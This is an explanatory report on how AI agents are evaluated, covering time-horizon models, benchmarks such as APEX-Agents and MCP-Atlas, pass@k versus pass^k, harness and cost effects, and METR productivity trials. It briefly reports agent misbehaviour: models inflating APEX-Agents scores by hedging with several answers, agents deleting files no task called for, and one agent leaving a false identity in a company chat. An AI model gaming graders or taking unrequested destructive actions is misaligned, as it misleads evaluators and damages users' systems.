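How often an agent recovers from a mistake depends on whether anything alerts it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually got past explicit error messages but forgot details and final steps when no message prompted them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) presents a benchmark of errors that spread from one application to another and stay hidden for many steps. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no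 agent acted on the contradiction. Because they examined only failures, their figures don't measure how often agents catch such mistakes and go on to succeed.

### Ord's half-life model

The chain calculation requires someone to decide what counts as a step. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this by using human working time. The model assumes a constant hazard, the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of that time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of $h$ then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

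$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The exponential curve fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's S-curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter as long, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But people did better on long tasks than the curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

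Later evidence counted against a constant hazard for agents too. The current version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, puts 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, $k$:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

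The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls during a task if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for every model and about 0.37 for people. The choice of curve makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon, as an agent with a 10-hour horizon illustrates.

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, $k=0.6$ | METR's S-curve, $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
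| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |

In the fits that Ord discusses, the second and third curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, and it is impossible to tell from the data which is right.

The hazard can appear to fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It passes 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, an agent that passed 73% of one-hour tasks would pass only 8% of eight-hour tasks. The hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier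 kind. Ord raised this possibility in the first paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule it out and uses repeated runs of the same tasks to look for evidence. If the hazard is constant within tasks, an agent is as likely to pass a task in both of two runs as it is to pass a task twice as long in one run. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, that finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

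Even if the hazard rises, the reason could be either that errors accumulate during a task or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for agents. Zhao suggests testing agents on several lengths of the same task to separate the two explanations. Until someone runs that test, $p^n$ and the half-life can show how quickly reliability can decline, but neither is a dependable forecast for a particular workflow.

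### Finding the information

Most benchmarks give an agent the files it needs and few others. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much this helps. Hua and Lian rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records, and two industry experts turned eight events from the company's history into tasks, with 72 grading criteria in total. Three agents attempted every task in two conditions. In one, they could open everything an employee in the relevant job could see, which meant 775 files for half the tasks. In the other, they received only the files one of the experts had selected, typically nine.

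| | Everything the employee can see | Files an expert selected |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed after reading it | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Failures without reading it | 175 | 63 |
| Failures after reading it | 97 | 133 |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

Each condition produced 864 individual grades, so the counts are comparable. Agents that reached the evidence did about equally well in both conditions, so the extra files did harm mainly by making the evidence harder to find. In the tidier condition, the pass rate rose only half as much as access to the evidence, because agents found more evidence but still misused some of it.

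When a person selects the files in advance, the agent's benchmark score therefore includes some of that person's work. A company whose agents have to search its shared drives should expect a lower score than the benchmark's. If an employee chooses the files instead, the company should count the hours that takes. Selecting files can also change comparisons between agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files and by 7.7 with only the selected ones, so much of its lead came from being better at finding the relevant files.

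An expert's choice of files also affects the pass rate. Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task changed it by 6.6 points on average. On one task, both experts' selections lowered the score, possibly because they left out records that agents needed to interpret the evidence.

The size of the 8.7-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6 points, because the experiment used only eight tasks from one company. In the simulated company, no colleague replied and no file changed during a run. The experiment therefore isolates the difficulty of finding information and doesn't test how agents handle changing requirements or other people.

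### Messy tasks

METR's original study rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. Each additional feature lowered agents' success by roughly 8% compared with what the task's length predicted. Agents had particular trouble when they lacked clear feedback or had to find relevant information themselves, which fits Hua and Lian's result.

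Messiness did not seem to slow progress, however. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This supports extending METR's trend, but only to tasks about as messy as those tested. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness features and none had more than eight, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The judgement tasks METR added in November 2026 begin to cover this messier range.

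### Benchmarks with many applications

Several benchmarks now test work across applications. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to software. Each MCP server typically gives access to one application or service. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), or Toolathlon, has 108 tasks across 32 applications, and the tasks take 26.8 turns on average. Its prompts are deliberately vague, as real requests often are, and its verifiers check the final state of the applications. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 38.6% of the tasks. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 59.9%, according to LLM Stats.

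*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools, and 98.6% of its tasks need at least two servers. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, says that a task takes three to six tool calls and that in about a third of tasks the right next action depends on an earlier result. The agent gets 10 to 25 tools for each task, including some that are plausible but useless. In October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

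These two benchmarks allow a rough check of the chain calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.2% on MCP-Atlas. If a typical task there takes 4.5 calls, the success rate per call is about 95.7%. Over Toolathlon's 26.8 turns, that rate would give a score of 31%, but the model's actual Toolathlon score was nearly twice that. The benchmarks differ in tasks and grading, so the comparison proves little about either, but it suggests that multiplying per-step success rates from short workflows can greatly understate performance on longer ones.

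The number of applications is also a weak guide to difficulty. The HANDBOOK.md benchmark requires agents to follow a company's written policies while using internal tools and MCP servers. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 52.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 47.1%, 40 percentage points below its result on MCP-Atlas.

### Partial credit

As workflows get longer, a pass/fail score discards more information. Benchmark builders can instead give credit for milestones, which are intermediate results such as a finished backup. They can also use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks separately.

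MCP-Atlas combines a rubric with a pass mark. It divides each correct answer into claims, and a language model scores the agent 1, 0.5 or 0 on each. The agent passes if its average is at least 75%. In one task, the agent must find the abstract of a paper and details of the user's most successful advertising campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign, so it met two of the five claims, scored 40% and failed. On a task with four claims, however, an agent can get one entirely wrong and still pass. APEX-Agents requires the agent to meet every criterion.

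Partial credit makes sense if the value of the work adds up in the same way as the points. An agent that translates 180 of 200 help pages has done close to 90% of the useful work. But suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database in ten stages, and the last stage switches the company's software to the new database. After nine stages, the company still depends on the old database and is paying for both. If the agent instead copies 90% of the records and then makes the switch, a tenth of the customers disappear from the system, which is worse than doing nothing.

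A fairer measure is how much work the agent saves the person who finishes the job:

$$\text{credit} = 1-\frac{\text{hours to check and finish the agent's work}}{\text{hours to do the whole job without it}}.$$

Suppose the migration would take an engineer 20 hours. If checking and finishing the agent's nine stages takes five hours, the agent scores 75%. If the engineer spends four hours undoing the agent's work and then has to start again, it scores −20%. Measuring this for every failed run would take a lot of engineering time, and the result would depend on the engineer. An easier compromise is to give no credit when a run fails an essential criterion, as FrontierCode does with its blockers.

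Milestones have a further weakness in long workflows. *ASIWorld* found that agents tend to miss small steps at the end of a long job, and in a migration those steps may make the rest of the work useful. Rubrics that list only achievements also miss damage. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" would score zero for the code and the server, the same as an agent that did nothing, although it left a false identity in the company's chat system.

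### Evaluating the whole system

A coding agent often works as one part of a larger system. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, June 2026) argues that benchmarks should evaluate what it calls the system harness, which includes the agents, the tasks that people or other agents assign to them, the code and services they change, the background material they receive, and the checks on their work. In the researchers' own system, one agent splits a requested feature into smaller issues in an issue tracker, a shared list of the work that remains. Other agents write, review and test the code.

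The checks work at different speeds. Tests and compilers return results in seconds or minutes, reviews take minutes or hours, and evidence such as customer complaints or reversed changes takes days or weeks to appear. Gorinova and colleagues consider the slowest signals closest to the truth, but these are the hardest to trace to a particular cause. They propose using these slow signals to find out which faster checks to trust.

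Gorinova and colleagues mainly object that developers can't learn what to fix from a single pass rate. Wang and colleagues found an example in 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had mostly blamed one of the other agents. Gorinova and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to test components separately as well as together, just as programmers test both individual functions and whole programs. They also want verifiers that accept different designs, and leaderboards that require details of the harness and environment.

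One obvious objection to measuring components separately is the cost. Hua and Lian spent about $18,000 on eight tasks, including $13,000 on experts, and their agents and grader cost about $26 a run. Suppose a system has five components with two versions of each. At $26 a run, testing all 32 combinations four times on each of 100 tasks would take 12,800 runs and cost about $333,000. Changing one component at a time would require only six configurations and cost about $62,000, but it can miss problems that arise when two changes interact. Gorinova and colleagues reply that choosing a system based on misleading scores costs even more, and that even one component-level measure would help. They give no figures to support the cost comparison. All six work at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents.

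Nobody can give two systems exactly the same test on a live project, because the project changes after every accepted patch and its reviewers learn from each attempt. Hua and Lian's three rebuilds of their company were identical file by file, but only because they had frozen the company and left out colleagues who could respond. Simulated colleagues would restore some of the interaction, but their behaviour could also affect the score.

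## Repeated runs, harness and cost

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even when nothing in the test changes. A model's output is partly random, and a small early difference, such as which file the agent opens first, can change the rest of the run. One run per task therefore can't show how dependable an agent is.

### Passing once and passing every time

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with pass@k (at least one of $k$ attempts passes) and pass^k (all $k$ pass). If an evaluator runs a task $n$ times and $c$ runs pass, the standard estimates for that task are

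$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The evaluator then averages them over all tasks. $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$, so the second estimate is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only passes. If six of eight runs pass, 15 of the 70 groups of four contain only passes, and pass^4 is 21%. Raising the observed pass rate to the fourth power would give 32%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

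Two invented agents show how much a pass rate can hide.

| | Agent H | Agent J |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always passes the same 60% of tasks | Passes every task 60% of the time |
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 60% | $0.6^8$ = 1.7% |
| pass@8 | 60% | $1-0.4^8$ = 99.9% |

pass@k suits work where a cheap, trustworthy check can pick out a good attempt and bad attempts do no harm. A programmer who can test eight versions of a function and keep one that works should prefer J. The check has to be good, though, and maintainers reject many patches that pass their projects' tests. pass^k suits repeated work that takes effect without review, such as issuing refunds. For many different jobs that an agent attempts once each, pass@1 is the right number, because it gives the expected share of jobs done.

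pass^8 is not the chance of completing eight different tasks. If someone draws eight tasks at random from a large collection, both agents have a 1.7% chance of passing all of them. H's advantage is that its failures are predictable. After a trial, a company could keep giving H the tasks it passes and send the rest to people, but no such sorting would help with J.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows the company's rules, and uses tools that read and change a database. The verifier compares the final database with the correct one. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 115 tasks, such as exchanges and changes of address. In 2024, GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

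### Eight runs of APEX-Agents

APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, applied the same idea to longer jobs. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 client projects, producing an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only with those files. The agent gets one prompt and nine applications but no web search, and it fails if it takes more than 250 steps. Vidgen and colleagues ran eight agents eight times on every task, for a total of 30,720 runs. The last column below is pass@8 minus pass^8, the share of tasks an agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

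| Agent (January 2026) | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 30.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied on pass@1, but Opus was more consistent. All four agents were much closer to H than to J. If Gemini 3 Flash had passed each task 24% of the time, its pass@8 would have been 89% and its pass^8 practically zero. Instead, it failed 63% of the tasks in all eight runs.

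pass^k is also more sensitive to grading mistakes, because one wrong fail spoils the whole set. A language model graded APEX-Agents, and in a comparison with human labels it failed 1.9% of the criteria that agents had met. With about four criteria per task and independent errors, a flawless agent would have a pass@1 of 93% but a pass^8 of only 54%. The real effect is probably smaller, since a grader is likely to treat similar answers alike.

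*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September revision that cut the benchmark to 240 tasks. Models had been raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with one right answer, since the old grader checked only whether the right one appeared. The new grader gives no credit for such hedging. The revision also puts details the agent needs into emails and other project files. Some models searched for these details in one run but not in the next, and the gap between pass@4 and pass^4 widened. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass@1, at 68.6%, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4, at 56.3%.

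Scores have risen since. Mercor, the company that runs the benchmark, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1% on its results page, *APEX Benchmarks*. Each score has a margin of error of more than four points, so their order is uncertain. Mercor now runs each task three times and averages the results into pass@1, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*. Averaging makes the score steadier, but a buyer can't tell from it whether an agent resembles H or J.

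### Consistency, robustness and severity

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, actions and resources used |
| Robustness | The share of normal accuracy that remains after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
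| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the consequences are |

The outcome consistency score is the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the pass rate on task $t$ over five runs. Agent H scores 1. Agent J's true value is 0.04, but its expected score from five runs is 0.23, because a few runs often agree by luck. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a pass rate.

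Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and on 26 τ-bench tasks without known grading errors. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Results varied between runs even when the researchers turned off random sampling where they could. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. The study used one harness per benchmark, so the models' reliability may differ with other harnesses.

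They define the safety score as

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}],$$

with a severity of 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for medium ones and 1 for serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall average because good results elsewhere could hide rare disasters. The product can hide them too. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of runs scores the same as one that commits a serious violation in 2.5%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a few agent failures are catastrophic although most are benign, so counts at each level of severity are more informative. In the first APEX-Agents results, for example, agents deleted files in 36 runs although no task called for it, and GPT-5.2 was responsible for 21 of them.

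How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant when someone reviews its output, but unacceptable when it works unattended.

### Why a score belongs to a model and its harness

An agent's score can change with the harness even when the model stays the same. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in its developer's harness than in a public one. On SWE-bench Pro, only 4.9 points separated the highest and lowest scores of six leading models run in one standard harness.

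Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tried to separate the two contributions. They crossed four models with four harnesses on up to six benchmarks, with four runs of each task, and divided the runs into three groups:

- The run ended abnormally, for example because it timed out.
- The run ended normally but left nothing that the verifier could grade.
- The run ended normally with a gradable result, right or wrong.

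Failures in the first group suggest problems with the interface, time limits or error recovery. Failures in the second suggest problems with how the agent submits its work, and wrong results in the third suggest poor planning or poor tool use.

Changing the harness reversed some rankings. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but lost by 32% to 63% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Kimi K2.7's scores on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, also varied widely between harnesses. It averaged 12 out of 100 in Codex CLI and 70 in OpenCode, even though all 400 runs in Codex CLI produced a gradable result and only 88% of those in OpenCode did.

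Kimi could evidently do much of the work, and two other models scored about 60 on ClawMark in Codex CLI, so the problem lay in combining Kimi with that harness. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi planned an action but never issued it in 7% of its Codex CLI runs and 41% of its runs in a third harness, Pi CLI, where it also scored 12. But the runs with this pattern scored barely lower than the others, so the cause remains unclear.

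Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, give a reason not to generalise from such cases. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, and also repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed when they switched harness, the same as when they reran the same setup. On the easier tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models. Large differences appeared only with particular combinations of model and harness. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, whose replies it did not continue after they hit a length limit. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

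The two studies used mostly different models and harnesses, which may explain why their results differ so much. How researchers connect a harness to a benchmark also matters. Liu and Han cite a test in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Their own results suggest that choosing among mature, well-connected harnesses usually changes the score little, but nobody can know in advance which combinations are exceptions.

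The harness can still greatly affect cost. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, but Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

Hardy and colleagues recommend testing in several harnesses if the aim is to judge the model. A company that will deploy one particular combination of model and harness can treat the harness as part of what it measures.

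#### When the turn limit changes

Limits on turns and cost are part of the harness too. At the launch of SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks. The leaderboard describes this older setting as 50 turns with a cost cap. Early runs with up to 250 turns and no cost cap gave 36.3%, and the current leaderboard lists the same model at 41.8%. GPT-5's score thus rose by 18.5 points, about a third of the later rise in the benchmark's best score to 80.3%.

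Both limits changed, so the case does not isolate the effect of turns. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research work, varies only the number of tool calls. Success rose when the limit went from five to ten, so a tight limit can cut off agents that would have succeeded. Raising it further to 15 hardly helped.

Some evaluators restart an agent with an empty memory when it reaches the turn limit. *Glasseek* (2026) objects that this gives extra attempts only to the tasks that ran out of turns. With a limit of $B$ turns and up to $K-1$ restarts, an agent can use $KB$ turns on one task. The paper recommends setting a total budget for each task and publishing the turns, restarts and time that agents used.

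### The cost of an accepted result

A buyer pays for failed runs and for review as well as for successes. Let $c$ be the average cost of a run, $r$ the cost of reviewing its result and $p$ the chance that it is correct. Suppose the reviewer makes no mistakes and has the agent try again until it succeeds. The first attempt costs $c+r$, and with probability $1-p$ the buyer is back at the start. The expected total $K$ is therefore

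$$K = c+r+(1-p)K, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K=\frac{c+r}{p}.$$

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives the version without review, $c/p$, which is infinite for a task the agent can never solve.

Now suppose the reviewer accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong results, and each one later causes a loss $L$. The reviewer accepts an attempt with probability $p+(1-p)\alpha$, so the expected cost per accepted result becomes

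$$K=\frac{c+r+(1-p)\alpha L}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

If $L$ is left out, careless review appears to save money, because the buyer accepts more results for the same spending.

In a hypothetical comparison, one agent costs $1 a run and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $12 a run and succeeds 80% of the time. Review costs $60 an hour.

| Cost per accepted result | Cheap agent (60%) | Expensive agent (80%) |
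|---|---|---|
| Perfect review, 6 minutes | $11.67 | $22.50 |
| Perfect review, 1 hour | $101.67 | $90.00 |
| 6 minutes, 10% of wrong results accepted, $100 loss each | $17.19 | $24.39 |
| 6 minutes, 10% of wrong results accepted, $500 loss each | $42.19 | $34.15 |

The agent with the lower pass rate is the better choice when review is quick and mistakes are cheap. If review is perfect, the expensive agent becomes the better choice once review takes more than 32 minutes. If review takes six minutes and misses 10% of wrong results, the expensive agent becomes the better choice once each mistake costs more than about $289.

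These formulas assume that every retry has the same chance of success, as it does for agent J. Agent H would fail the same 40% of tasks on every retry. Smaller differences between tasks also raise the cost. If the cheap agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% on the rest, its average is still 60%, but it needs 2.2 attempts per task instead of 1.7, and its cost with quick, perfect review rises from $11.67 to $15.56.

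A sensible buyer would stop retrying at some point. If the agent gets one attempt and a person then does the failed jobs for $h$ each, the expected cost with perfect review is

$$c+r+(1-p)h.$$

With $h = \$100$ and six-minute reviews, the cheap agent costs $47 per job and the expensive one $38. This calculation is probably often the more realistic one, because most failed tasks in the APEX-Agents results failed every time.

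The run cost must be an average over all runs, including failures. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one. The cost of a typical run can also be far below the average. For one combination of model and harness, Zhang and colleagues found that the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of the tokens.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

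Many evaluators now plot each agent's score against its cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* does this for its own version of APEX-Agents and adds a Pareto line, which joins the agents that no other agent beats on both measures. If review costs and the consequences of mistakes are the same for every agent, the best buy is on this line, but which agent that is depends on the buyer.

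With cost on the horizontal axis, the line from the origin to an agent's point has slope $p/c$, so the agent with the steepest line has the lowest cost per pass before review. Ranking agents by this slope can favour one that is nearly useless. The cheapest model in Artificial Analysis's comparison, gpt-oss-20b, costs $0.0085 per task. If it passed only 1% of tasks, each pass would cost $0.85 in model fees, but about $600 if every attempt also needed a $6 review.

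Agents with similar scores can also use very different numbers of tokens. In the first APEX-Agents results, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were statistically tied on pass@1, but Flash used about 22 million tokens per successful run and GPT-5.2 about 4.5 million. Prices per token differ between models, so their costs do not differ by the same ratio.

One objection to these plots is that prices change too quickly for any ranking to last. A provider can change a price overnight without changing the model. In the example with six-minute, perfect review, the expensive agent would cost less per accepted result than the cheap one if its run cost fell from $12 to below $3.33. The ranking can change even if both agents' run costs fall by the same percentage. If both fell by 90%, an accepted result would cost $10.17 from the cheap agent and $9.00 from the expensive one, because review would then make up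 most of the cost.

The objection is a good reason to date every plot and to publish the underlying quantities along with the dollar costs. Liu and Han, for example, record cached input, uncached input and output tokens separately and multiply them by list prices. Anyone with those counts can recalculate the costs when prices change and add their own review time. The counts also go out of date when a new version of the model or harness uses a different number of tokens for the same work.

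## Effects on real output

The cost of an accepted result applies when an agent attempts a job alone and a person then accepts or rejects the work. Many developers instead use agents as tools in their own work, and their employers want to know how much more the developers get done. Uplift is the change in people's speed or output when they have access to AI.

Uplift depends on an agent's ability and on how people use it. Suppose a developer lets an agent try a two-hour task and does it by hand if the agent fails. With the same 50% pass rate, the developer saves half an hour on average if prompting and checking take 30 minutes, but loses 15 minutes if they take 75.

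### A trial of early-2025 tools

A randomised trial randomly assigns when developers may use AI. Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't would mix up the tool's effect with differences between the people and their work.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR with 16 developers. Each developer listed real issues from an open-source project they already worked on, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that issue. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after review.

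Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Developers also could not reserve AI for the easy tasks. Because they defined each task before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Earlier field studies that counted lines, commits or pull requests lacked this protection.

The researchers measured the change in completion time as

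$$S=\frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]}-1.$$

| Source | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the developers down by an estimated 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%), and they did not notice. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts show that the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

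The setting helps explain the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. AI slowed them down more on issues they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. An earlier trial with 96 Google engineers, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), found that AI cut the time spent on one set task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Those engineers presumably had less of an advantage over the AI, since they had not chosen the task from their own projects.

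Becker and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often implement the core of an issue in these projects but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests for similar reasons. An agent can therefore do well on a benchmark and still create more work for an experienced developer than it saves.

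The result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Time horizons have since grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. Becker and colleagues warned that newer models might speed up the same developers, and that even with the same tools, results might differ on new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why the follow-up was inconclusive

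METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), cover more than 800 tasks. AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new developers (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero.

METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

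Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven out of ten equally long tasks and 60% on the other three. The true average saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks with 60% savings, a perfectly run trial would measure 19%, and if they hold back all of them, it would measure 10%. The better AI gets at some tasks, the more of them developers may hold back, so a real improvement could be hard to detect.

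Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on each task. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but it would need more participants to detect the same effect, and even fewer people would agree to work without AI for the whole study. Giving everyone a set task would also prevent participants from choosing which tasks to include, but would lose the realism that made the first trial informative.

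### Which tasks count

Even a perfect trial has to specify which work it measures, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. In May, METR (2026) gave the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests in the same day.

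| Work measured | Time without AI | Time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old tasks: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| The new tasks: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

The increase in value should lie between the figures for the old and new tasks. The figure for the old tasks leaves out what the engineer gains by switching to work that AI has sped up, while the figure for the new tasks includes work that was not worth doing when it took longer. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.7, or by 41%. When AI makes pull requests five times as fast instead of twice as fast, the three figures are further apart: 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks.

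METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it much less work. For example, an agent might take an hour to build an elaborate dashboard that would have taken an engineer a week by hand. The agent saves a lot of time on the dashboard, but the project may hardly benefit.

The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. That assumption may not always hold, because the developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

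METR (2026) found a similar gap between speed and value when it surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people answered at least tenfold to two or more of the value questions. METR could examine published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

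### From pull requests to releases

Researchers who study real output have to choose a unit, just as benchmark designers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

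AI may not have caused all of this. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also looked at developers at the same company whose AI use did not change. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

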